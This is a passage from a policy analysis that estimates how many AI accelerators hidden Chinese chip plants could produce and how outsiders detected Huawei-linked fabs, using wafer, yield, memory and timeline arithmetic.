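The manufacturing process takes longer to acquire than the machines. Its hundreds of steps have to work on the plant's particular machines, and engineers tune them by running trial wafers, measuring the results and changing settings. SMIC needed two years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm, which TechInsights considered faster than TSMC or Samsung, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough*. A plant starting at 28 nm has further to go, since its engineers also have to learn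 to make transistors with fins.

Patel and colleagues call it trivial to change what a tool is used for after installation. That may be nearly true of one etching machine in a company that already has a working 7 nm process, which is why the SMIC bridge is the most worrying of the four cases. The claim is much less true of a plant like Pensun or Si'En, unless someone gives the plant that process.

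A plant might get an advanced process from another company. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two latest 7 nm-class processes to the contract chipmaker Huali Microelectronics (HLMC) and its sister company Hua Hong, at the government's direction. They name no source for this. If they are right, a plant could skip much of the research, though reproducing the process would probably still take many months. *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hua Hong Grace completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5 percent of HLMC. Hua Hong Grace is known for specialty chips, and *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (Li, 2026) describes stable mass production at 40 nm and a growing 12-inch plant in Wuxi. Nothing suggests that Wuxi makes 7 nm chips, but an outsider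 can no longer infer from the group's best-known products that all its plants use mature processes.

### What installed machines can do and what buyers declare

The American Enterprise Institute argues that export controls rely too heavily on the process generation and purpose that buyers declare. It reports that Chinese companies legally bought older immersion machines and then upgraded them to make chips that would otherwise have required EUV. It also describes a lithography machine designed for 28 nm that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips.

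To show what the machines could do, the institute takes the 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese buyers obtained in 2024. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it never stops. It concludes that the 90 machines could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers. The arithmetic roughly works:

90 × 2.4 million ÷ 80 steps = 2.7 million wafers a year

This figure is a generous upper limit. It assumes that every machine runs day and night at its rated speed, makes no 28 nm chips and never waits for an etching tool. If the repeated exposures come on top of the 80 steps, the total is lower. In December 2024 CSIS put SMIC's actual 7 nm output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, a small fraction of the upper limit. The calculation still supports the institute's main point, because a buyer's declaration that a machine is for 28 nm does almost nothing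 to limit what the machine can print.

The institute would therefore regulate machines by measurable properties, such as the wavelength, the size of the lens opening and the alignment accuracy. These properties are a better basis for a declaration than a generation's name, but the specification at the time of sale may be out of date if a machine has been upgraded. Import records may also miss some machines. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) cites reports that a Chinese-made immersion machine has entered mass production.

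### Telling a mature plant from a relabelled one

The number of each type of tool in a plant reveals more than the types alone. A plant that really makes 28 nm chips should have about as many immersion machines, etching chambers and deposition chambers as its declared output requires. A plant with twice as many may be preparing to expand, or it may be making wafers that need twice as much processing. Its owner should be able to show which. Since December 2024, the US government has told exporters to treat a non-advanced fab's order as suspicious if the fab's technology level does not require the equipment, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

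Measuring tools deserve particular attention because a fab must constantly check that repeated patterns are aligned. A plant that makes chips for washing machines has little reason to measure alignment to half a nanometre on every batch. It might own one tool that can do this for research, but a row of them beside the lithography machines would be hard to explain.

Masks and process records are better evidence of what a plant makes than its tools, which mainly show what it could make. A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. A product that needs more than 80 masks, with several for a single layer, is very unlikely to be a 28 nm chip. The fab's production system also records each wafer's route from machine to machine, so repeated cycles of coating, etching and stripping on the same layer would be noticeable. Managers could falsify these records, but they would have to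 make them match the machines' running hours and the plant's chemical use.

A finished chip is harder to fake. Ahmad and Wagner found that the lowest wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, a mark of quadruple patterning. A laboratory could recognise such a chip whatever its maker called the process. But it could not tell which building had processed the chip, and in a pair of buildings like SMIC's, the one for mature processes might have no advanced chips to give inspectors. The evidence there would be half-processed wafers arriving and leaving on the overhead track, which inspectors would see only if the agreement treated the two buildings as one plant.

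## How many AI chips the plants could make

To estimate how many AI accelerators a fab could supply, an analyst needs to know how many wafers it processes, how large the dies are and how many of them work:

accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. It matters separately because an assembly fault can ruin good dies and the memory mounted beside them.

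### A hidden line of 5,000 wafers a month

Suppose a hidden line processes 5,000 wafers a month and makes dies for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025. According to Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, this chip has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by 665 mm² gives 106 dies. Rectangular dies do not fit the wafer's round edge, so a standard approximation subtracts the incomplete ones:

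(π × 300²) ÷ (4 × 665) − (π × 300) ÷ √(2 × 665) = 106 − 26 = 80 dies per wafer

If 40 percent of the dies work, the line produces:

5,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.40 = 1.92 million good dies a year

1.92 million ÷ 2 = 960,000 accelerators before packaging losses

Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent for Huawei's recent chips, which would leave about 768,000 working accelerators.

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and delivers roughly 300 petaflops (300 million billion calculations a second), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That is 0.78 petaflops per chip, compared with 0.989 for the H100 at the precision Epoch AI uses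 for the 910C, so a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100. By that measure, the hidden line would add about 610,000 H100-equivalents a year. It might add only 460,000 in use, because The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei’s secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) puts the 910C at roughly 60 percent of an H100 for inference (running trained models).

The table varies the wafers and the yield. Each cell gives working 910Cs per year, with H100-equivalents in brackets.

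| Wafers per month | 20 percent yield | 40 percent yield | 60 percent yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77,000 (61,000) | 154,000 (123,000) | 230,000 (184,000) |
| 5,000 | 384,000 (307,000) | 768,000 (614,000) | 1.15 million (922,000) |
| 20,000 | 1.54 million (1.23 million) | 3.07 million (2.46 million) | 4.61 million (3.69 million) |

The yield is the least certain of these numbers, and 40 percent may be generous for a new plant. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a die's chance of escaping them drops exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm², assuming that 70 percent of them work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, the yield for a 665 mm² die would be:

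e^(−0.26 × 6.65) = 18 percent

The simple formula somewhat underestimates the number of usable chips, because designers can often switch off the damaged part of a large die and still sell the chip. But a newcomer to 7 nm production would probably start with results closer to the left-hand column than the middle one.

Huawei has since moved to smaller dies, probably for this reason. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm². A wafer holds about 143 such dies, and the same defect rate gives a yield of 35 percent. The hidden line could then make about 1.2 million working Ascend 950s a year. Each is equivalent to half an H100, so the total is about 600,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as for the 910C at the more optimistic yield. But the 950 needs SMIC's newest process, which might be harder to copy in a hidden plant and may well have more defects.

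An extra 600,000 H100-equivalents a year would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 production, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000, but less than 3% of Nvidia's, which it estimates at 23 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it ships as much in about four weeks as the hidden line would make in a year. The line would matter far more under an agreement that held both countries to low limits than it would today.

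### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's output in 2026

Estimates of China's 7 nm-class capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative. In February 2026, however, Nikkei's sources put China's total output of comparable chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), the goal was 100,000 within one to two years, with a further 500,000 by 2030.

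Both estimates of current production could be roughly right, because plants can produce less than their capacity, which is the amount their installed machines could process. One missing tool can leave others idle. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment early but might not be able to form production lines with it that year because the supporting equipment had not arrived. *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports Zhao's remarks and quotes the Swiss bank UBS as putting "advanced" capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025.

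Tom's Hardware reads UBS's figure as including 22 and 28 nm chips. If that is right, 7 nm chips make up only part of the figure, which supports the lower estimate. But UBS's quoted sentence refers to "capacity expansion", so the bank may have meant the capacity added during the year rather than the total. Basing a treaty limit on any of these numbers would be risky.

Sources agree more closely about Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, which is close to what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web gives a target of 1.6 million "dies", but it probably means finished chips, because the same article reports orders for nearly 800,000 new chips on top of a similar number of older ones. If it does mean dies, the target would be only 800,000 two-die accelerators.

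Huawei appears to have made more AI chips in 2026 than Patel and colleagues confidently forecast in September 2025. They expected output to fall to around 300,000 Ascends in 2026 unless more foreign memory reached China. They were right that memory would be scarce, but they thought slower memory was unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei designed a chip that probably uses slower memory, and Epoch AI attributes half of the year's production to that chip.

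The formula implies that SMIC would need around 11,000 wafers a month to make all the chips in Epoch AI's total for 2026, which is within even Nikkei's low estimate of China's output. The total includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, in two versions that share the same processor dies. With the poor yield calculated above and 20 percent lost in packaging, these would need about 53,000 wafers over the year, or 4,400 a month. The remaining 430,000 chips are 910Cs, which would need about 6,300 more wafers a month if SMIC had to make all their dies from scratch.

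Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month can produce millions of Ascend dies per month. They presumably mean millions per year, because 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked.

SMIC could make more Ascend dies than it does, but it would have to turn other customers away. It also makes phone processors, and Liang and Li describe 15 chip designers competing for its 7 nm-class lines. A hidden fab could devote all its capacity to AI chips. At 5,000 wafers a month, it could produce about as many Ascend 950 dies as Huawei needed for all its 950s in 2026.

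### Could the Huawei-linked plants outproduce SMIC?

The strongest claim about the network's capacity comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report on three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency* (2025) reports that their combined output could exceed the current capacity of similar lines at SMIC. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), citing the same Financial Times report, adds that this would happen once the plants were fully ramped up.

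The comparison was also with SMIC's 2025 output. SMIC intended to double its 7 nm output the following year, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025), so the new plants might match SMIC's 2025 output and still be far behind its output in 2026. Within two weeks, Patel and colleagues left out both qualifications when they wrote that reporting suggested the fabs' combined production "by next year could entirely exceed SMIC".

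None of these accounts gives a number of wafers, but SMIC's estimated capacity gives a rough idea of what the claim would require. To match SMIC, three plants would each need to make about 7,000 wafers a month if SMIC was making 20,000, or 15,000 if it was making 45,000. Neither size is unusual for a modern fab, and SMIC has announced mature-node plants several times larger. A state willing to lose money could build three such lines if it could get the tools and make the process work.

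Most of the evidence for the claim concerns what Huawei has bought and built. Patel and colleagues say it has spent more than $9 billion on chipmaking tools and that large new cleanrooms are under construction. They also expect Huawei and SMIC to work together on yields, which would help the new plants avoid some of SMIC's past mistakes. The Korean claim about five advanced plants includes no wafer figures. Wccftech infers "massive production capacities" mainly from Huawei's needs.

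In early 2026, Pengxinwei and Dongguan Guangmao were still building pilot lines and development capacity, according to a Nikkei report cited by Tom's Hardware. TrendForce describes Pengxinwei as a research base for Huawei's chips, with pilot production lines, and Guangmao as aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. Tom's Hardware considered SMIC the only company in China that could then make 7 nm-class chips. If each of the two pilot lines handled 1,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield, together they could supply about 150,000 accelerators a year, which would be useful to Huawei but far below SMIC's output.

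Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is a useful comparison because it has decades of experience and, reportedly, Huawei's help. It can now make 7 nm-class chips but expected to reach only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. It would be surprising if three newer companies had each secretly overtaken it.

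The Financial Times claim is therefore plausible for late in the decade but very unlikely for 2026. The 5,000 wafers a month used in the example is about the capacity of Hua Hong's new line. It is a reasonable upper estimate for a single hidden plant in the next few years, rather than a typical one.

### High-bandwidth memory

A hidden line would also need somebody to supply memory for its dies. Each 910C carries eight stacks of HBM, so the example requires:

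960,000 × 8 = 7.7 million stacks a year

This figure includes the packages that fail, because their memory is usually lost too. All the estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 are below it, most by a wide margin. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can together supply memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950s of a version that uses four larger stacks. That is roughly a million stacks in finished chips, and it covers only Huawei's share, which Epoch AI puts at three quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's.

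The highest estimate comes from AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, which expects about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The arithmetic works only if the 7 million are whole stacks:

7 million × 0.70 yield ÷ 8 = about 610,000

If they really were single memory dies, with eight to a stack, there would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators. Even if they were full stacks, the hidden line would need more than China's entire production.

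Later reports suggest that some of these forecasts were too high. According to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, CXMT was still testing HBM3, the generation that newer accelerators need, and industry insiders doubted that the company would reach mass production during 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese memory maker was yet making HBM in volume. If so, even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators may be more than domestic memory can support this year.

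The supply of memory limits how large a hidden fab is worth building. The two million HBM stacks that CXMT is expected to make in a year would fill 250,000 packages, which need 500,000 good dies. At 80 dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, a line could make those dies with only about 1,300 wafers a month. A larger line would produce dies that had to wait for memory. Even the small line would use all of CXMT's expected HBM, leaving none for the accelerators that China makes openly.

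#### Smuggled stacks and slower memory

Smuggling is one way around the limit. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, which reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and described one route into China. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors that are deliberately almost useless, because whether US rules restrict such a package depends on its processor. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and lift off the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules.

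This route may keep some production going but could hardly supply a large hidden fab. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a newer type, now costs about $4,000. At that price, 7.7 million stacks would cost $31 billion, more than twice the $12 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year. A government might pay that much, but buying on that scale would also push up the price. The Information gave no volumes, so nobody outside the trade knows how many stacks arrive this way. Epoch AI estimates that there are enough for 80,000 Ascend 950s in 2026, but calls that figure highly speculative.

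The more important way around the HBM shortage is to use other memory. Epoch AI thinks that one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM, and the chip went into mass production when China had very little HBM. Others describe the memory as HBM of Huawei's own design, and Downing notes that its maker is unknown. If an unidentified Chinese company were already making HBM in quantity, that would matter a good deal to a verifier, but Epoch AI's explanation is simpler and fits the memory's low bandwidth.

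The substitute memory has lower bandwidth, so the 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and processor, compared with 4 for the HBM version. The 950PR suits the first stage of inference, in which a model reads a long prompt and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It is worse at generating the answer, because it then has to read the model from memory repeatedly. A hidden line making such chips could still reach about 600,000 H100-equivalents by the arithmetic measure, but the chips would be less useful than that number suggests. The HBM shortage therefore limits the kinds of AI chip China can make more than it limits the total number.

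#### What SwaySure could add

SwaySure's contribution is likely to remain small for several years. Its capacity is far below the unconfirmed target of 140,000 wafers a month. If it reached that target and gave HBM the same share of its capacity as CXMT does in 2026, about 9 percent, it would make roughly 12,000 HBM wafers a month. That is two fifths of the 30,000 that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote to HBM by the end of this year.

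SwaySure's first chips may not be suitable either. Jim Handy expects each to hold 8 gigabits, or 1 gigabyte, so an Ascend with 128 gigabytes of memory would need 128 of them. That is far too many to arrange neatly around a processor, so SwaySure would need denser chips even for an accelerator that used ordinary memory.

The memory limit will probably weaken over time. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, forecasts that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI expects SwaySure and Fujian Jinhua to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about all Chinese memory makers, it calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times as much as this year. An agreement that relied on scarce memory to keep hidden fabs harmless might therefore work in 2027 but fail a few years later.

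### Dies and memory already in storage

Huawei has already obtained a large supply of AI dies without a hidden fab. According to Patel and colleagues, it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC while SMIC struggled to increase production. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

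These dies are equivalent to a year and a half of production by the hidden line in the example:

2.9 million ÷ 1.92 million = 1.5 years

After packaging losses, the dies TSMC made for Huawei could yield about 1.2 million 910Cs, or more than 900,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei hid that it was the customer, but TSMC is one of the most closely watched companies in the industry and made the dies in its well-known fabs. A search for secret factories would therefore have missed them.

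Chinese companies stockpiled memory in a similar way. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks acquired from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the total, and its estimate of what was left at the start of 2026 can be reconstructed:

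13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks received

10.4 million − 7.6 million already used = 2.8 million left

2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 packaging yield = 280,000 910Cs

The stockpiles of both dies and memory are probably almost gone. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest of both during the year. These are models of consumption, and no outsider has counted Huawei's actual stock. A small error in the share of memory stacks Huawei received would change the remainder considerably. If Huawei got 90 percent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have started 2026 with 4.1 million, almost 50 percent more.

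Dies from SMIC may now be replacing those from TSMC in storage. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an older chip with one die. They expected Huawei to ship only 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 910Bs. Those would take 1.8 million dies, including those lost in packaging, and some of these dies came from TSMC. If the forecast was right, at least 700,000 dies were left over for lack of memory. But SMIC may have made fewer dies when it became clear that there was no memory for them.

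Huawei may also still have access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei kept obtaining networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, including some made on a 5 nm process, but they do not document this as they do the earlier Ascend dies. These chips are not accelerators, but getting them from TSMC would leave SMIC more capacity to make Ascends.

Stored dies made before a compute agreement began could make its initial count of chips too low. A state could declare all its finished accelerators but leave out bare dies, which have no memory and cannot yet run anything. The dies would take little space to store. A carrier holds 25 wafers, so a full year's production from the example line would fit in 2,400 carriers. The state could package the dies later, when HBM was easier to get. The declaration would therefore have to cover dies and wafers as well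 as packaged chips, and the agreement would need a way to check packaging plants, because stored dies must be packaged before anyone can use them.

Unlike a fab's output, a stockpile does not grow, and its dies become outdated. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the peak speed of Huawei's by next year, and the gap will be even larger for a die that TSMC made in 2024. Old dies would keep their value for longer under an agreement that froze chip technology.

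### From groundbreaking to volume production

Few Chinese 7 nm plants are publicly known to have gone from groundbreaking to volume production, so the usual time has to be estimated from the partial histories of the Huawei-linked plants. The reported Huawei fab at Guanlan had been under construction since 2022 and was probably still at least a year from full operation in May 2025, which suggests four years or more. Pengxinwei was still at the pilot stage in February 2026, more than four and a half years after its founding. SwaySure appears to have had a memory line running within four and a half years of registering.

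Four to five years is a reasonable estimate for a new Chinese company under sanctions. A plant with a ready-made process and experienced engineers, or a converted mature fab, could be quicker.

The first wafers also take months to become usable accelerators. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to completion, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Epoch AI's model uses a five-month lag, but for memory wafers.

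These delays create a large difference between a hidden plant that is ready when an agreement begins and one that a state starts building afterwards. Suppose the agreement lasts five years. A finished plant that matches the example of 5,000 wafers a month starts its first wafers on the day the agreement takes effect. Eight months later it begins to deliver accelerators, and it has four years and four months of deliveries ahead of it:

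768,000 × 4.33 = 3.3 million accelerators

Now suppose the state breaks ground on that same day and needs four years to reach production. In the fifth year the new plant runs at half its intended volume, with a yield of 20 percent. Only wafers started in the first four months of that year can become accelerators before the agreement ends:

2,500 × 4 × 80 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 2 = 64,000 accelerators

The first plant would deliver about 50 times as many AI chips as the second. Both estimates assume enough memory is available, which is doubtful for the first plant. Memory is less of a problem for the second, which needs little of it and needs it later. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but a state that wanted a useful hidden supply within five years would have to start well before it signed the agreement.

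Some plants would fall between these two cases. A state might have a finished building with no machines in it, or machines in storage and no working process. Companies sometimes buy equipment long before they can use it, as SMIC did with its idle tools, and China's large purchases of lithography machines in 2024 may have left other companies with unused machines too. If a building and most of its tools were already in place, the remaining work might take one or two years instead of four.

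Construction has already begun at Guanlan, Pengxinwei and Dongguan Guangmao, so it would predate any agreement signed in the next few years. The locations of these plants are at least partly known, so an unnoticed plant at the same stage would be more worrying. If a fab takes four or five years from groundbreaking to deliver large numbers of chips, a hidden one that could do so in 2028 is probably already under construction.

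## How outsiders found the plants and how long it took

The journalists and foreign governments who looked for these plants had no right to enter them, and the companies had reason to hide Huawei's involvement. The time it took to find the plants is therefore a rough guide to how long a Chinese fab can stay hidden without inspections. Four cases have enough known dates to measure that time: Pengxinwei, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (now Pensun) and the neighbouring sites at Guanlan.

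### The dates

| Plant | Founding or groundbreaking | First press report | First report of its purpose | First report of a Huawei link | US listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei | Company: June 2021 | October 2022 | October 2022 (28 nm chips, later 14 and 7 nm) | October 2022 | December 2022 |
| SwaySure | Company: March 2022 | June 2022 | June 2022 (memory) | August 2023 at the latest | December 2024 |
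| Pengxinxu | Unclear | August 2023 at the latest | August 2023 (28 and 40 nm logic chips) | August 2023 at the latest | December 2024 |
| Guanlan sites | Construction: 2022 | May 2025 | May 2025 (7 nm processors at one site, memory and tools at the others) | May 2025 | Huawei in 2019, SwaySure and SiCarrier in December 2024 |

Bloomberg published the first press report on Pengxinwei. According to Clarke's *Huawei, Shenzhen support creation of local foundry*, Bloomberg reported that the company had bought land in December 2021 for 158 million yuan (about $23 million) and that satellite images showed buildings nearly complete. Newspapers covered SwaySure within three months of its registration. Table.Media's *Memory chip champion planned* (28 June 2022) gave an opening date of early 2024 and a budget of 300 billion yuan. That budget was 60 times SwaySure's registered capital, so it was probably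 an aspiration or a mistake. The earliest firmly dated report on Pengxinxu is the American trade group's warning of August 2023, though the group said other outlets had reported on the plants months before. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, the Financial Times report on Guanlan gave previously unpublished details.

Counting in calendar months gives these delays:

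| Plant | Start to first press report | Start to reported Huawei link | Reported Huawei link to US listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| SwaySure | 3 | 17 | 16 |
| Pengxinxu | Unknown | Unknown | 16 |
| Guanlan sites | 29 to 40 | 29 to 40 | None (all three companies were already on the list) |

The range for Guanlan depends on when in 2022 construction began. The range also makes the whole group seem better hidden than it was, because newspapers had already mentioned SwaySure's planned Shenzhen factory in 2022. The surprise in 2025 was the third plant, which the Financial Times attributed to Huawei itself.

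Some of the delay was probably due more to inattention than to concealment. Clarke notes that Huawei's plans for a 28 nm production line were public in August 2020, ten months before Shenzhen's city investor set up Pengxinwei. The investor also described Pengxinwei in its annual report for 2021. If that report came out in the middle of the following year, as the next one did, a reader could have found the company a few months before Bloomberg wrote about it.

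### Building, purpose and controller

Outsiders learned what each plant was supposed to make as soon as they learned it existed. They sometimes took longer to learn of its connection to Huawei. In SwaySure's case, they learned of the connection 14 months after the first articles about the plant, which had already named the city as the owner.

These dates show when claims were first made, and confirming them is much harder. In December 2026, 66 months after Pengxinwei's founding, there was still no public proof of who directs it. The ownership of the supposed Huawei plant at Guanlan was in dispute within weeks of the first report. Finding out who controls the plants has therefore taken longest, and the search continues. What the plants make is nearly as uncertain, because no laboratory has publicly identified a chip from Pengxinwei or Pengxinxu. However, Pengxinwei was still at the pilot stage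 in early 2026, so it may have had little to identify.

Later reports did not always have better information. Clarke wrote in a 2022 summary that Pengxinwei would start at 28 nm in 2025 and then move to 14 and 7 nm. A year later, the trade group listed it as a maker of image sensors and radio chips, so a reader who relied on the newer list would have missed the plan that matters most for AI.

For a verifier, the useful comparison is between the time it takes to find a plant and the time the plant needs to reach volume production. If a new Chinese fab needs four to five years from groundbreaking, outsiders found the Guanlan plant with some time to spare:

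48 − 40 = 8 months at worst

60 − 29 = 31 months at best

If heise online is right that the plant was already running in May 2025, outsiders had no warning before it started. Pengxinwei is a clearer case of early detection. The Standard's *Huawei works way around ban* reports that the company expected its first machines in the first half of 2023 at the earliest, and the United States blacklisted it in December 2022. A converted mature fab would give outsiders much less warning, because they would not see a new building go up.

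### Foreign tool sales and servicing

Chipmaking tools are probably the strongest evidence, because a fab cannot work without them, only a few companies make the best ones, and those suppliers would notice purchases as large as Huawei's. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. If SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which they consider affiliated with Huawei, were included, the group would rank second only to TSMC.

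The suppliers noticed, since three of the plants were among their biggest customers, but they had no commercial reason to tell anyone. By the time Patel and colleagues published their estimate in late October 2024, the network had spent most of about $13 billion over two years. Newspapers had named the plants long before that. Bloomberg's first report on Pengxinwei mentioned tool orders, but otherwise the sales data mainly showed the public the size of a network that people had already found by other means. A government that can require toolmakers to report their sales would learn much more and learn it sooner.

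Sales figures are also better at revealing a large network than a single small line. Take the example of a hidden line processing 5,000 wafers a month. The American Enterprise Institute puts a 7 nm chip at about 80 lithography steps and the most an immersion machine can do at 2.4 million exposures a year:

5,000 × 12 × 80 = 4.8 million exposures a year

4.8 million ÷ 2.4 million = 2 machines

Machines stop for maintenance and sit idle when no wafers are ready. If they average 40 percent of their maximum output, the line needs five machines. If a dozen critical layers each need four exposures instead of one, it needs seven or eight. That is probably too many, because older machines can print the coarser layers. The institute values the 90 or so immersion machines that China bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, so five to eight would cost roughly $300 million to $600 million. That is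 less than a tenth of what Patel and colleagues think the network spent on foreign tools that year. A buyer could hide an order of that size within the legitimate orders of a large mature fab.

Servicing chipmaking machines may reveal more about a secret plant than selling them does. If each machine needs specialised maintenance every six months, a line with five to eight machines would need 10 to 16 visits a year, and the visiting engineers would know the address. But US policy has reduced the number of foreigners who make such visits. American toolmakers began withdrawing staff from China after the October 2022 controls, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, according to Fortune (2024). Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines at that time. A secret plant could try to avoid using foreign engineers by training its own staff, but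 it would risk more breakdowns.

### Satellite images, water and power

A fab is a very large building, and commercial satellites photograph Shenzhen often. Heise online describes Planet Labs images from 2022 and April 2025 that show the Guanlan complex appearing over that time. Images of the construction therefore existed for up to three years before a newspaper explained them. Archived images are excellent for dating a plant once somebody has pointed to it, but anyone searching the images for an unknown plant has to pick it out from all the other factories going up in southern China.

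Satellite images show little about a plant's purpose and almost nothing about who controls it. OODA Loop's summary says the Guanlan factories share a distinctive style. That suggests a common designer or developer, but the city of Shenzhen could have supplied either. A production line installed inside an existing factory might not change the images at all.

Fabs also use a lot of electricity, very pure water and specialised gases. Electricity use could show when an empty cleanroom starts running day and night, which a photograph cannot. In a relabelled plant, repeated patterning would increase the power and chemicals used per wafer. But outsiders do not normally see a Chinese factory's utility bills, and such data has played almost no part in the public search.

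The closest substitute is what contractors have disclosed. In October 2023, Taiwan's economics minister told lawmakers that four Taiwanese firms at the Huawei-linked sites were working on waste water and environmental projects, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan to probe suppliers helping Huawei build chip plants under the radar*. A large waste-water system indicates heavy industrial processing, but a memory plant needs one as much as an AI processor plant does.

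### Contractors and recruits

Bloomberg identified three of the four Taiwanese firms by visiting Shenzhen in late August 2023. Reporters outside a vast, nearly finished site could tell who employed the workers only by the company names and logos on their safety vests, according to OODA Loop. Workers from another Taiwanese builder were at a second site across town. The fourth firm, a chemical-systems company called Cica-Huntek, had announced on its website that it had won contracts with Pensun and Pengxinwei. It removed the notice after Bloomberg asked about it.

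This kind of evidence is easy to destroy, and anyone serious about secrecy would ban the vests first, but contracts are harder to erase. After Bloomberg's report, Taiwan's government agreed to check whether the firms had stayed within the scope of the China business it had approved. The government may therefore have had records of some of the work before any reporter arrived, though possibly without Huawei's name on them.

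SwaySure's recruitment exposed it almost immediately, because the company announced that it had hired Yukio Sakamoto. Its chief executive, Liu Xiaoqiang, had kept a low profile since leaving TSMC three years earlier and was using the mainland spelling of his name, according to Deng and Pan, but a Taiwanese newspaper still recognised him as a former manager of TSMC plants. Few people can run a fab, and former colleagues notice when one of them quietly leaves for Shenzhen. An article posted on SemiWiki lists ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and Screen as earlier employers of engineers now working in Huawei's chip effort.

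An employee's knowledge is often more valuable than a photograph, because an engineer on a production line knows which process it runs. Most claims about advanced production at these plants come from unnamed insiders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production, and the history of these plants somewhat supports that view. But a reader cannot tell whether an unnamed source worked on the line or heard a rumour from someone who did.

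### Company records, patents and site visits

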